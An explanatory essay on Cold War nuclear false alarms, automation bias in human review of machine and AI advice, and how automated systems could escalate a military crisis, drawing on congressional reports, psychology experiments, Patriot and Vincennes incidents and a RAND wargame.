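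In 1979, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation reached the live displays. Newspapers mistakenly reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, and many accounts repeat the error. After four months of tests, Hartinger (1980) told the Air Force's chief of staff that investigators could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it. NORAD built a separate test centre to keep test data off the live system, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981), a report by Congress's auditors.

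### The faulty chip of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at SAC headquarters in Nebraska showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's officers rang NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but the duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared and then showed Soviet land-based missiles. Soon afterwards, the Pentagon's screens showed missiles from submarines.

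Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated for the Armed Services Committee. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, they reported that officers rejected the warning within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and the attacks shown at different command posts didn't match.

The fault was in a routine message that NORAD sent constantly to check its communication lines. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. A failing chip, worth 46 cents, replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD's staff couldn't see the error because they had no display of what they were sending. On 6 June, engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and it produced another false warning. *Another False Tactical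 Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo from that afternoon, records that some bomber crews started their engines again.

Some of the reaction on 3 June came after officers knew the alarm was false. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior commanders, mainly to make sure everyone understood there was no attack. But such a conference also required Pacific Command to ready its airborne command post. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander confirmed there was no threat.

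Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had "in no way" come close to starting a nuclear war. Starting the engines protected the bombers in case of an attack, but sending them to bomb anything would have taken many more decisions. GAO officials were less reassured, telling Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions." The senators' conclusion fits the evidence better on how near a launch was, because the alarm never reached the stage that would have involved the president. Still, a cheap component had made bomber crews prepare for war twice in four days.

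### The Soviet satellites of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a bunker outside Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched one land-based missile, then four more. Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he told them it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the system had misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile exhaust.

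Petrov gave his reasons in interviews after the Soviet Union collapsed. He expected an American first strike to use hundreds of missiles, not five. The satellite system was new, and he didn't fully trust it. Ground radars showed nothing, though they couldn't detect missiles beyond the horizon and might not have picked up real ones until several minutes later. He admitted that he had not been sure, and put the odds at about even.

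The alarm came at a dangerous time. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard. Soviet leaders also feared a surprise attack. In a speech, Yuri Andropov, who headed the KGB before he became Soviet leader, made it the agency's "main objective" not to miss Western preparations for a nuclear strike (National Security Archive, 2018). The United States was about to station Pershing II missiles in Europe. According to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*, these missiles could hit targets in the western Soviet Union in as little as eight minutes, while Soviet sensors gave 15 to 30 minutes' warning of an American attack.

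Petrov had no power to launch. If he had reported the warning as real, the decision would have gone to the general staff and Andropov, who might have waited for the radars. Russia's mission to the United Nations argued in 2006 that nobody would have launched on data from a single system. That may have been the procedure, but nobody knows whether frightened leaders would have followed it with only minutes to decide.

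The 1995 alarm began on 25 January, when scientists launched a rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it looked like a missile from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to blind Russian defences with a high-altitude nuclear explosion before a larger attack. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews. The warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides activated the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. By most accounts he had less than ten minutes to decide. Officers tracked the rocket until they could see that it was heading away from Russia, and it fell into the sea near Spitsbergen.

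Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time. In 1995, unlike in the two American cases, an unresolved warning reached the person who could order a launch. It is unclear how seriously he considered launching. Relations with Washington were fairly good, and some Russians suspected him of playing up the episode to distract from the war in Chechnya. The evidence for both Russian cases is weaker than for the American ones because it comes mainly from interviews and public statements, not declassified records.

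### Why most alarms are false

When attacks are very rare, even a good sensor will produce more false alarms than real ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is real:

(*p* × *d*) ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Here *p* is the chance of an attack before taking the alarm into account (the "prior"), *d* is the share of attacks the sensor detects, and *f* is how often it gives an alarm when there is no attack. With invented figures of 1 in 100,000 for *p*, 99% for *d* and 1 in 1,000 for *f*, an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real.

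Suppose the sensor checks for an attack 10 million times, and 100 of those checks occur during a real attack. It detects 99 of the attacks but also gives about 10,000 false alarms, so only 99 of about 10,100 alarms are real.

A second sensor of the same quality that makes its mistakes independently would confirm 98 of the 99 detected attacks but only about 10 of the 10,000 false alarms. If both sensors reported an attack, the chance that it was real would be about 91%. This is why American practice requires two kinds of sensor. Cutting the first sensor's false alarms to a tenth would help much less, raising the chance that an alarm was real only from 1% to about 9%.

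How much a second sensor helps depends on how independent it is of the first. If 1 in 100 of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that also triggers the second, the 91% falls to about 47%. If 1 in 10 does, it falls to about 9%. In 1979, NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon all saw the same attack on their screens, but their agreement didn't confirm it because the warning came from one computer. In 1980, the faulty chip sent different numbers to different command posts, which made the warning less convincing than if everyone had received the same plausible numbers.

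The real record also contains many false alarms. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 occasions between January 1979 and June 1980, about two a week, when officers met to evaluate a possible threat to North America. None was an attack, but four went on to a threat assessment conference. (GAO counts a fifth, on 6 June 1980, but according to that day's White House memo the alarm did not reach this level.) Staff also held 3,703 routine conferences about other events. Warning systems have to tolerate some false alarms, because a satellite that ignored every ambiguous flash of heat might miss a real launch.

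No country has ever launched a nuclear attack on another nuclear state, so the prior, *p*, is a judgement and the weakest number in the calculation. It also changes with events. If officers in a crisis put it at 1 in 1,000, an alarm from one sensor would have about a 50% chance of being real. They would be right to take the alarm more seriously, even though the sensor would be no more reliable. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argued that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have been far more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension.

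A false alarm in one country could also make a false alarm in the other more believable. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the 1979 error was "fraught with a tremendous danger." In 1980 journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and respond with one of their own. An official replied that he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones.

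### What an automated rule would have done

Whether a machine would have launched in these cases depends on the rule its builders gave it. The table compares a rule to launch on a warning from any single source with a rule to launch only when satellites and radar agree.

| Incident | Main reasons for doubt | Would one source have been enough to trigger a launch? | Would a two-sensor rule have triggered one? |
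|---|---|---|---|
| 1979, test data | Satellites and radars had detected nothing | Yes, if the source was NORAD's display | No |
| 1980, faulty chip | Sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers made no sense | Yes, if the source was NORAD's messages | No |
| 1983, satellite alarm | Few missiles, a new system, nothing on radar | Yes | No |
| 1995, research rocket | It flew away from Russia | Possibly, before its course was clear | Uncertain, because the rocket was real |

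These cases give supporters of automation a good argument. In 1979 and 1980, officers mostly compared one source with another, and a computer can do that faster and without panic. NORAD automated part of the job after June 1980 by adding software to check that each outgoing message matched its source data. An automatic retaliation system like Perimeter would not have launched in any of the four cases, because it launches only after nuclear explosions.

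The American records also contain a real example of people following a single-source rule. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber crews on any indication of an attack. He followed them, as a machine would have, and the crews started their engines although there was no attack. SAC then told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should first compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors.

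A two-sensor rule has its own weaknesses. Radars detect a long-range missile only well after launch, so waiting for them to confirm an attack takes time, and the attack might destroy them first. The rule also doesn't help when the sensors correctly detect a missile but its target is unclear. In March 1980 a Soviet submarine fired four missiles in a training exercise near the Kuril Islands. According to National Security Archive records, early tracking of one showed possible landing points that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Five minutes into the conference, officers established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. A machine could also wait for a clearer track, but its designers would have to decide in advance how long it should wait.

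Petrov's reasoning would be harder to automate. A system programmed to ignore any attack of five missiles or fewer would have held fire in 1983, but in 1995 Russian officers feared such an attack, a single missile to blind their defences. An enemy who learned of the limit would also know how many missiles it could fire without a response. Petrov could take into account his own distrust of the satellite system, which the system's designers were unlikely to have programmed into it.

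### What the good endings prove

None of these incidents led to a nuclear war. If a false alarm had ended in a full exchange, there might be no historians left to study it. Because of this survivorship bias, the known cases make people look more reliable than they may be.

Four cases would be too few even without this bias. If officers had an even chance of judging each alarm correctly, they would still get all four right one time in 16. They also dismissed the 147 possible threats that Hart and Goldwater counted, but most of those were probably much easier to judge. The list of serious cases isn't complete either, since the public didn't learn of a false alert on 28 May 1980 until 2012.

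After the June alarms, Brown warned Carter that misleading signals would recur but promised, in a memo quoted by Time, that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken." The record was too short to justify that confidence. Sagan thought officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes to avoid asking whether the system's design was at fault. The Arms Control Association overstates the role of luck when it credits luck for the outcome of the Cold War alarms. In 1979 and 1980, officers could check the warnings against independent sensor data, which designers had provided for that purpose, and the data exposed the errors within minutes. Luck better explains 1983, when the officer on duty happened to distrust his equipment and thought he might well be wrong.

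People also caused some of the errors. In March 1980, test data entered the American warning system as real data on two consecutive days. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a computer at a new radar site treated a simulated missile as real on the first day, and an operator in Australia set a switch to the wrong position on the second. Staff caught both errors quickly. In 1995, Norway's notice would have prevented the alarm if Russian officials had passed it on. Replacing people with machines would remove some mistakes of this kind, but people would still have to test and maintain the machines.

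Doubting a warning also carries risks. Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers who were so good at spotting bad data could have coped with a real attack that arrived amid that data. After hundreds of false alarms, staff may expect the next alarm to be false. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the 1979 alarm that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about handling them disturbed him.

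Survivorship bias does not justify automating launch, however. An automated launch system would have no public record of handling actual false alarms, and if it failed badly enough, there might be nobody left to compare its performance with Petrov's.

### What better sensors and AI could add

In *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the Union of Concerned Scientists warned that technical faults and human errors may eventually combine and convince leaders that an attack is real. Fewer false alarms would make that less likely, and *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways AI might reduce them. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected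 launch with that of earlier ones, or look for unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor.

These tools would have helped more in some of the four cases than in others. Software that looks for odd patterns could easily have caught the random twos of 1980. It might have recognised the sunlit clouds of 1983 if its training data included similar reflections. The test data of 1979 would have been harder to catch, because they were designed to resemble an attack. In 1995, a perfect classifier would have identified a rocket, but the Russian radar crews needed Norway's letter, and matching launch notices to radar tracks doesn't require AI. Agahi argues that AI may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context to judge whether it is a threat.

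The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a roundtable where experts thought AI could improve intelligence analysis, but that using it to combine data from early-warning sites might make accidental error more likely. One panellist also valued the slowness of human communication because it gives a crisis time to cool.

Combining data is risky partly because it can remove the independence that makes a second sensor useful. If one AI model merges satellite and radar data before anyone sees either, an error in the model could make both appear to confirm an attack. Using the earlier figures, if such an error caused just 1 in 10 of the first sensor's false alarms, an alarm from both sensors would have about a 9% chance of being real, although officers might believe the chance was 91%. In 1979 and 1980, officers at SAC and the Pentagon found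 the mistakes because some sensor data reached them without passing through NORAD's computers. A modern system could keep this protection by showing officers the separate sensor readings alongside the model's assessment.

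## Automation bias: why people approve what a machine tells them

Separate sensor readings help only if officers look at them and are prepared to overrule the machine, as Petrov was. He distrusted his new equipment, but someone who has worked with a reliable machine for years may check it less.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine without enough checking. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a bus that software has labelled a military truck. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine gave no alert, as when an analyst overlooks a school beside a target because the software hasn't marked it. A rule that a person must approve every attack gives that person a chance to stop errors of commission, but it does less to prevent errors of omission because there is no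 alert to prompt a check.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that this kind of deference could shift a person from being in the loop to being merely on it. The person would still formally be in the loop, but if they approve whatever appears on the screen, they delay the decision while adding very little judgement to it.

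### The flight-simulator experiments

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier ran many of the founding experiments in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one with 80 students. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving circle while they watched four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone, or their aircraft passed a marked point on the map, they had to press the right button. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

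Each student faced 100 events over eight short flights. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Of the six unannounced events, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, or 41%, while those without it missed 3%. Students with the aid could have spotted each wrong instruction by glancing at the instruments, but they followed an average of 3.92 of the six, or 65%, and almost a quarter of them followed all six.

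Even so, the aid made people more accurate overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. But the aid alone was right about 88 events, so the students barely improved on it, even though they had completely accurate instruments and could have corrected all twelve of its errors.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alert system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway, though they later wrote on a questionnaire that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In a separate study, 75% of crews with automatic sensing shut down an engine, compared with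 25% of those using paper checklists. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* adds that crews who received wrong automated cues talked to each other less before deciding than crews with paper checklists. A second crew member is less useful as a check if the first doesn't consult them.

### Why people stop checking

Skitka's students relied too much on the aid even though they underrated it. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so blind faith in the machine doesn't explain these results. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, but this is a correlation, so the feeling may not have caused the errors.

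Psychologists already knew that people often put in less effort when they share a task, which they call social loafing. In one experiment that Skitka cites, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. Sharing a task with a computer may have the same effect. The computer's designers may also put in less effort, accepting a higher error rate because they expect a person to catch the mistakes.

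People are less likely to check an automated aid that has a good record. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Lauren Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that a 2016 research review by Lyell and Coiera found people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If an aid is wrong once in 100 times, someone who checks it will usually find no error, so checking starts to seem a waste of effort.

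Other work also leaves people less attention for checking. Skitka's students had to keep the joystick moving throughout, which took most of their attention. When people are busy, they look for quick signs that an output is sound. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which reviews several studies of this habit, reports that some users took fluent writing or the presence of citations as evidence of accuracy, and that experienced programmers assumed an AI agent's code was correct if it passed its tests. An officer reading a well-written assessment from a large language model could easily do the same.

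### What a reviewer lets through

The value of a human check depends on how many of the machine's errors the reviewer catches. If *e* is the share of cases in which the machine is wrong, and *c* is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, the share of cases in which an error gets through is:

*e* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose a machine is wrong in 1% of cases, so it makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases. Reviewers who catch 90 of those errors wrongly approve 10, while reviewers who catch only 20 wrongly approve 80. Both systems have a human in the loop, so they would count as equally safe under a rule that required only a person's approval.

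Making the machine more accurate can lead to more wrong approvals if reviewers then check it less carefully. Suppose engineers cut the machine's error rate from 1% to 0.5%, and reviewers, who now trust it more, catch only 50% of its errors instead of 90%. Wrong approvals rise from 0.1% of cases to 0.25%.

Extra reviewers, like extra sensors, help only if they are independent. Two people who each catch 90% of errors, and whose misses are independent, would let errors through in only 0.01% of cases. If the second person approves whatever the first has approved, the figure is 0.1%, the same as with one reviewer. Skitka tested students in pairs as well as individually, and the pairs made no fewer errors of either kind.

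### AI advice in national-security tasks

Most early studies were about aviation. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested a military task on a larger scale, surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden. In most rounds they answered, received advice from what the researchers described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

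Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. After AI advice, the study's model estimated that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI did so 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this. People also changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points when the advice came from AI.

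These figures measure how much people relied on advice, which is not quite the same as bias, because changing a wrong answer to a right one is sensible. The average participant got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and so had good reason to listen to advice.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To isolate automation bias, they looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could have worked out the right answer from the picture. They estimated that when the AI gave wrong advice in these rounds, cadets would follow it 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when told the adviser had been thoroughly tested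 as when told it was still being tested. The description made almost no difference to the civilians.

This is encouraging evidence for militaries that want to use AI advice, and it counts against the idea that soldiers will simply obey a computer. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but the study can't establish this. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the other group's 52%, although the statistical model adjusted for that. They also took the survey three years after the other group, when AI tools had become much more familiar. The cadets were students identifying pictures for a little course credit, so the results may not apply to tired officers in a war. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because participants never had to notice something that the adviser had missed.

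Expertise seems to help in other fields too, but only modestly. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors also got the answer wrong 66% of the time, and the online recruits 75.5% of the time.

### Patriot missiles in Iraq

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. On 23 March, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the signal that should have identified it as friendly did not get through. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy Hornet after the system misclassified it as a ballistic missile.

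Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. They believed a missile was heading for them. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

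This looks like a clear error of commission, but the crew's psychology is only part of the explanation. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. An army can't expect a crew that is apparently under attack to question a machine within a minute, after months of training them not to.

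The Patriot system mistook aircraft for missiles, and the human check seems to have offered little protection in the circumstances where it was most likely to be needed. An advocate of automation could reply that the Patriot existed to stop missiles that arrive too fast for a long discussion, and that a crew who questioned every warning might have died. That is a good reason to automate missile defence in some places, but it doesn't excuse the system's errors.

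### Target lists in Gaza

In April 2024, the magazine +972 reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected members of armed groups. It cited six Israeli intelligence officers. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male. According to the report, the military knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

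The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described the software as a database that helped analysts cross-check intelligence, and said that analysts had to verify independently that each target met the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

Kahn and colleagues also doubt the report, citing a later *Washington Post* investigation. They write that the claim about decisions taking seconds was "likely incorrect", and that the way the military used Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. The officers' accounts are anonymous, the military has an interest in denying them, and no public record shows how long reviewers typically spent on a target. Some reviews may have taken seconds while others were thorough.

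If the 20-second account is accurate, the check could not have caught many errors. A list of 1,000 names with a 10% error rate would contain about 100 people listed by mistake, and checking that each target was a man would remove only the women among them. But this would not necessarily be automation bias, because an analyst who spends 20 seconds on a name because of orders or quotas may know that the check is inadequate. The fault then lies with the commanders who set the pace and accepted the error rate, and warning analysts about bias would not solve the problem.

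### The Vincennes and the rejection of good advice

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's advanced computerised combat system, Aegis, correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification. They cite the case as the opposite of automation bias, although other writers sometimes cite it as an example of that bias because the ship had Aegis.

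The US Navy's investigation supports neither label very well. Aegis had recorded an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending and had sent a military code. The investigators thought stress had led the crew to distort the data unconsciously to fit the attack they expected. There is little sign that the crew distrusted Aegis, since they believed they were telling the captain what it showed.

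The Vincennes shows that people can corrupt good data before it reaches the person who decides, just as a faulty chip can. It is therefore a good case for more automation that checks what people report. Software could have compared the crew's reports with the recorded altitude and alerted the captain that they disagreed. He would still have made the decision, but he would have had a reason to doubt what he was hearing.

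People also often reject good advice from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In the West Point study, participants kept a wrong answer despite correct AI advice in about 45% of the trials compared. Cadets did so as often as civilians, even though they were better at resisting wrong advice. The cadets followed wrong advice in only 3.9% of these trials, compared with 9% for the civilians. Some of the rejections of correct advice may have had nothing to do with distrust of AI, since a person who feels sure of their first answer might ignore any adviser.

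As machines improve, rejecting their advice is more often a mistake. The Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports on an American experiment called DASH 3, in which people and AI systems drew up plans for military operations. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. The AI systems took less than a minute, and 97% of the best system's plans were viable. An officer who preferred the human plans out of habit would often choose a worse one. However, the experiment did not test whether busy officers would notice the 3% of that system's plans that were not viable.

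The earlier calculation left out the harm done when reviewers doubt too much. Suppose again that a machine is wrong in 100 of 10,000 cases and that reviewers catch 90 of the errors. If they also reject 5% of the 9,900 correct recommendations, they stop 495 good decisions to prevent 90 bad ones. The check is worth having only if a wrong approval does more than 5.5 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. It probably does for an air strike that can wait until the next day, but it may not when a missile is about to hit a ship. Starting a nuclear war on a false warning would clearly do more than 5.5 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting a real one, particularly for a country whose submarines could still retaliate.

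### What helps reviewers

The simplest remedies have done poorly. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka told some that they must verify every instruction from the aid, and added the word "Verify" to the instructions that half the students saw. Neither measure significantly reduced errors. Explaining automation bias worked better. Students who learned about both kinds of error and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. But they still followed more than two in five, and the explanation did not reduce errors of omission.

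The evidence for holding people accountable for their decisions is mixed. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied airline pilots in a simulator and found that telling them they would be accountable had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more. This gives some reason to doubt that making officers record their reasons would improve their judgement, because officers can learn to write the same sentence for every approval. Written reasons would still help investigators afterwards, and a supervisor who saw the same sentence 200 times would know something was wrong.

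Showing people a machine's reasoning and confidence, as many designers want to do, can make them worse at catching its errors. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways of showing an AI model's work to human raters. When the model was wrong, raters who saw its verdict along with its evidence and reasoning did much worse than raters with no help. Their odds of giving the right answer fell by about half, by the paper's estimate. Adding the model's confidence to its verdict also reduced accuracy. Raters who saw only the verdict, or help without a verdict, did not do significantly worse than those with no help.

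A system could instead use confidence scores to choose which cases go to a person. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which the model got wrong. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on the questions the model had got right, but made no significant difference on those it had got wrong. The paper concludes that people adopted wrong answers more often than not in the cases that most needed their judgement.

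*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for reviewing court cases and found more encouraging results. People using the assistant relied on some wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its mistakes. Legal documents are a favourable setting because the evidence is in front of the reviewer and doesn't change while they read. An analyst with a stable set of photographs and an afternoon to study them might do about as well, but a Patriot crew would not.

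These results favour showing people the evidence before the machine's verdict and having them commit to their own judgement first. Independent information has to be easy to use as well as available, since Skitka's students had perfect gauges and often ignored them. Interfaces matter even for experts. After comparing Airbus and Boeing cockpits, CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concluded that design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained pilots, and that no single approach is necessarily perfect. (CSET is a research centre at Georgetown University.)

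None of this works unless reviewers have enough time. One person could approve 1,000 targets in under six hours at 20 seconds each. At ten minutes each, the work would take 167 hours, or about 21 people working one eight-hour shift. Commanders who adopt AI to produce targets faster will be tempted not to hire the other 20. In a nuclear crisis, hiring more people wouldn't give them more time, because the deadline would depend on when the missiles were due to arrive.

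The most direct way to test a human check is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing nuclear decision tools with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, as they might be in a real crisis. Planted errors can also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, though reviewers who expect a test may look harder than usual. In nuclear warning, the tests would have to stay off the live screens, as the false alarm of November 1979 showed.

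## How automated systems and AI advisers can escalate a crisis

A reviewer who catches a machine's mistake prevents one bad decision, but in a crisis every decision also affects what the other side does next. Accidental escalation happens when a conflict grows through error, malfunction or misreading, without any leader intending it. People can cause it without computers, but automation could make it more likely in three ways. Machines on opposing sides could react to each other faster than anyone can intervene. A government could misread an action because it can't tell whether a person ordered it. AI advisers could lean towards force, so that leaders approve steps that each seem reasonable but lead to a war none of them wanted.

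### Machines that react to each other

According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2021), Chinese scholars call the point at which combat becomes too fast for people to control a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar". Commanders who handed operations to machines to keep up might lose control of how far the fighting went. Another name for this danger is "flash war", which recalls the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists flash war among the risks analysts expect from military AI.

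On 6 May 2010, a fund manager's program began selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts tied to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program sold faster when others traded more, regardless of the price. American regulators found that high-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume of trading, so the first program sold faster. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, for the day, having lost about 600 of those points in five minutes. It recovered most of the loss before the market closed. Prosecutors later charged a trader in London with contributing to the crash by placing orders he meant to cancel. But nobody had planned a crash, and the programs worked roughly as their builders intended.

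The same thing could happen between weapons. Suppose two automated systems each answer an attack after one second, and each response is 10% stronger than the attack it answers. After a minute, the latest response is about 300 times as strong as the first attack. If each response is 10% weaker, the exchange fades to almost nothing. But restraint on one side may not be enough. If one system responds at 95% of the strength of each attack and the other at 110%, the responses still grow nearly fourfold in a minute. Neither government is likely to know the other's setting.

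Real weapons would rarely behave like this. Ships and missiles take minutes or hours to reach their targets, ammunition runs out, and commanders can keep defensive systems separate from the weapons they would use to retaliate. The comparison with trading fits best where software carries out both the attack and the response. In a 2020 analysis, Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation gave defence against cyber and electronic attacks as the clearest case in which waiting for a person would take too long. Missile defence must also react quickly, but a sailor can supervise the system and intervene, and it fires at missiles already on their way. It may even calm a crisis, because a government whose ship survives has fewer deaths to avenge.

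In other ways, the analogy with the flash crash understates the danger. The market began to recover after the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of the most extreme trades. In a war, no neutral body can pause both armies at once, and nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Some trading firms' programs also stopped when prices moved sharply, which left fewer buyers and made the fall worse. An army that pauses alone leaves itself open to attack, so each side has a reason to wait for the other to stop first. The flash crash is good evidence that sensible programs can together produce a result nobody chose, but it is weak evidence of how often that would happen in a war.

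### Actions that the other side can't interpret

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, the pilot of an American U-2 spy plane got lost and flew over the Soviet Far East. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, complained to President Kennedy that such a plane could easily be mistaken for a nuclear bomber. Soviet officers had to consider whether the pilot was following orders or had made a mistake. If the aircraft had flown itself, they would also have had to consider whether its software had malfunctioned or had followed its instructions in a way its designers didn't foresee. American officials might not have known the answer either. A government that had ordered such a flight as a provocation could also blame the software.

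RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) was an early attempt to study these problems in a wargame. The game was set in a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States and American allies all had large numbers of autonomous systems. In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, China declared that it would impose its will on the region, and its AI system ordered one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then used submarines and drones to keep Japanese merchant ships in port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces, China shot down some of their unmanned aircraft.

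The allies decided this was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. China declared victory, but the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to accidental escalation in the game. Misunderstanding seems at least as important in the Foundation's account. The Americans couldn't tell what the blockade was for. China may have thought that attacking ships and aircraft without crews carried little risk, but its attacks drew in allied forces, which killed a Chinese crew. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals that governments send each other in a crisis, particularly those meant to calm it.

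Sending a signal through a machine is also difficult. The players showed resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had, much as a state might automate a threat to make it more believable. When Japan and the United States made their ships' missile defences fully autonomous during an exercise, China only watched.

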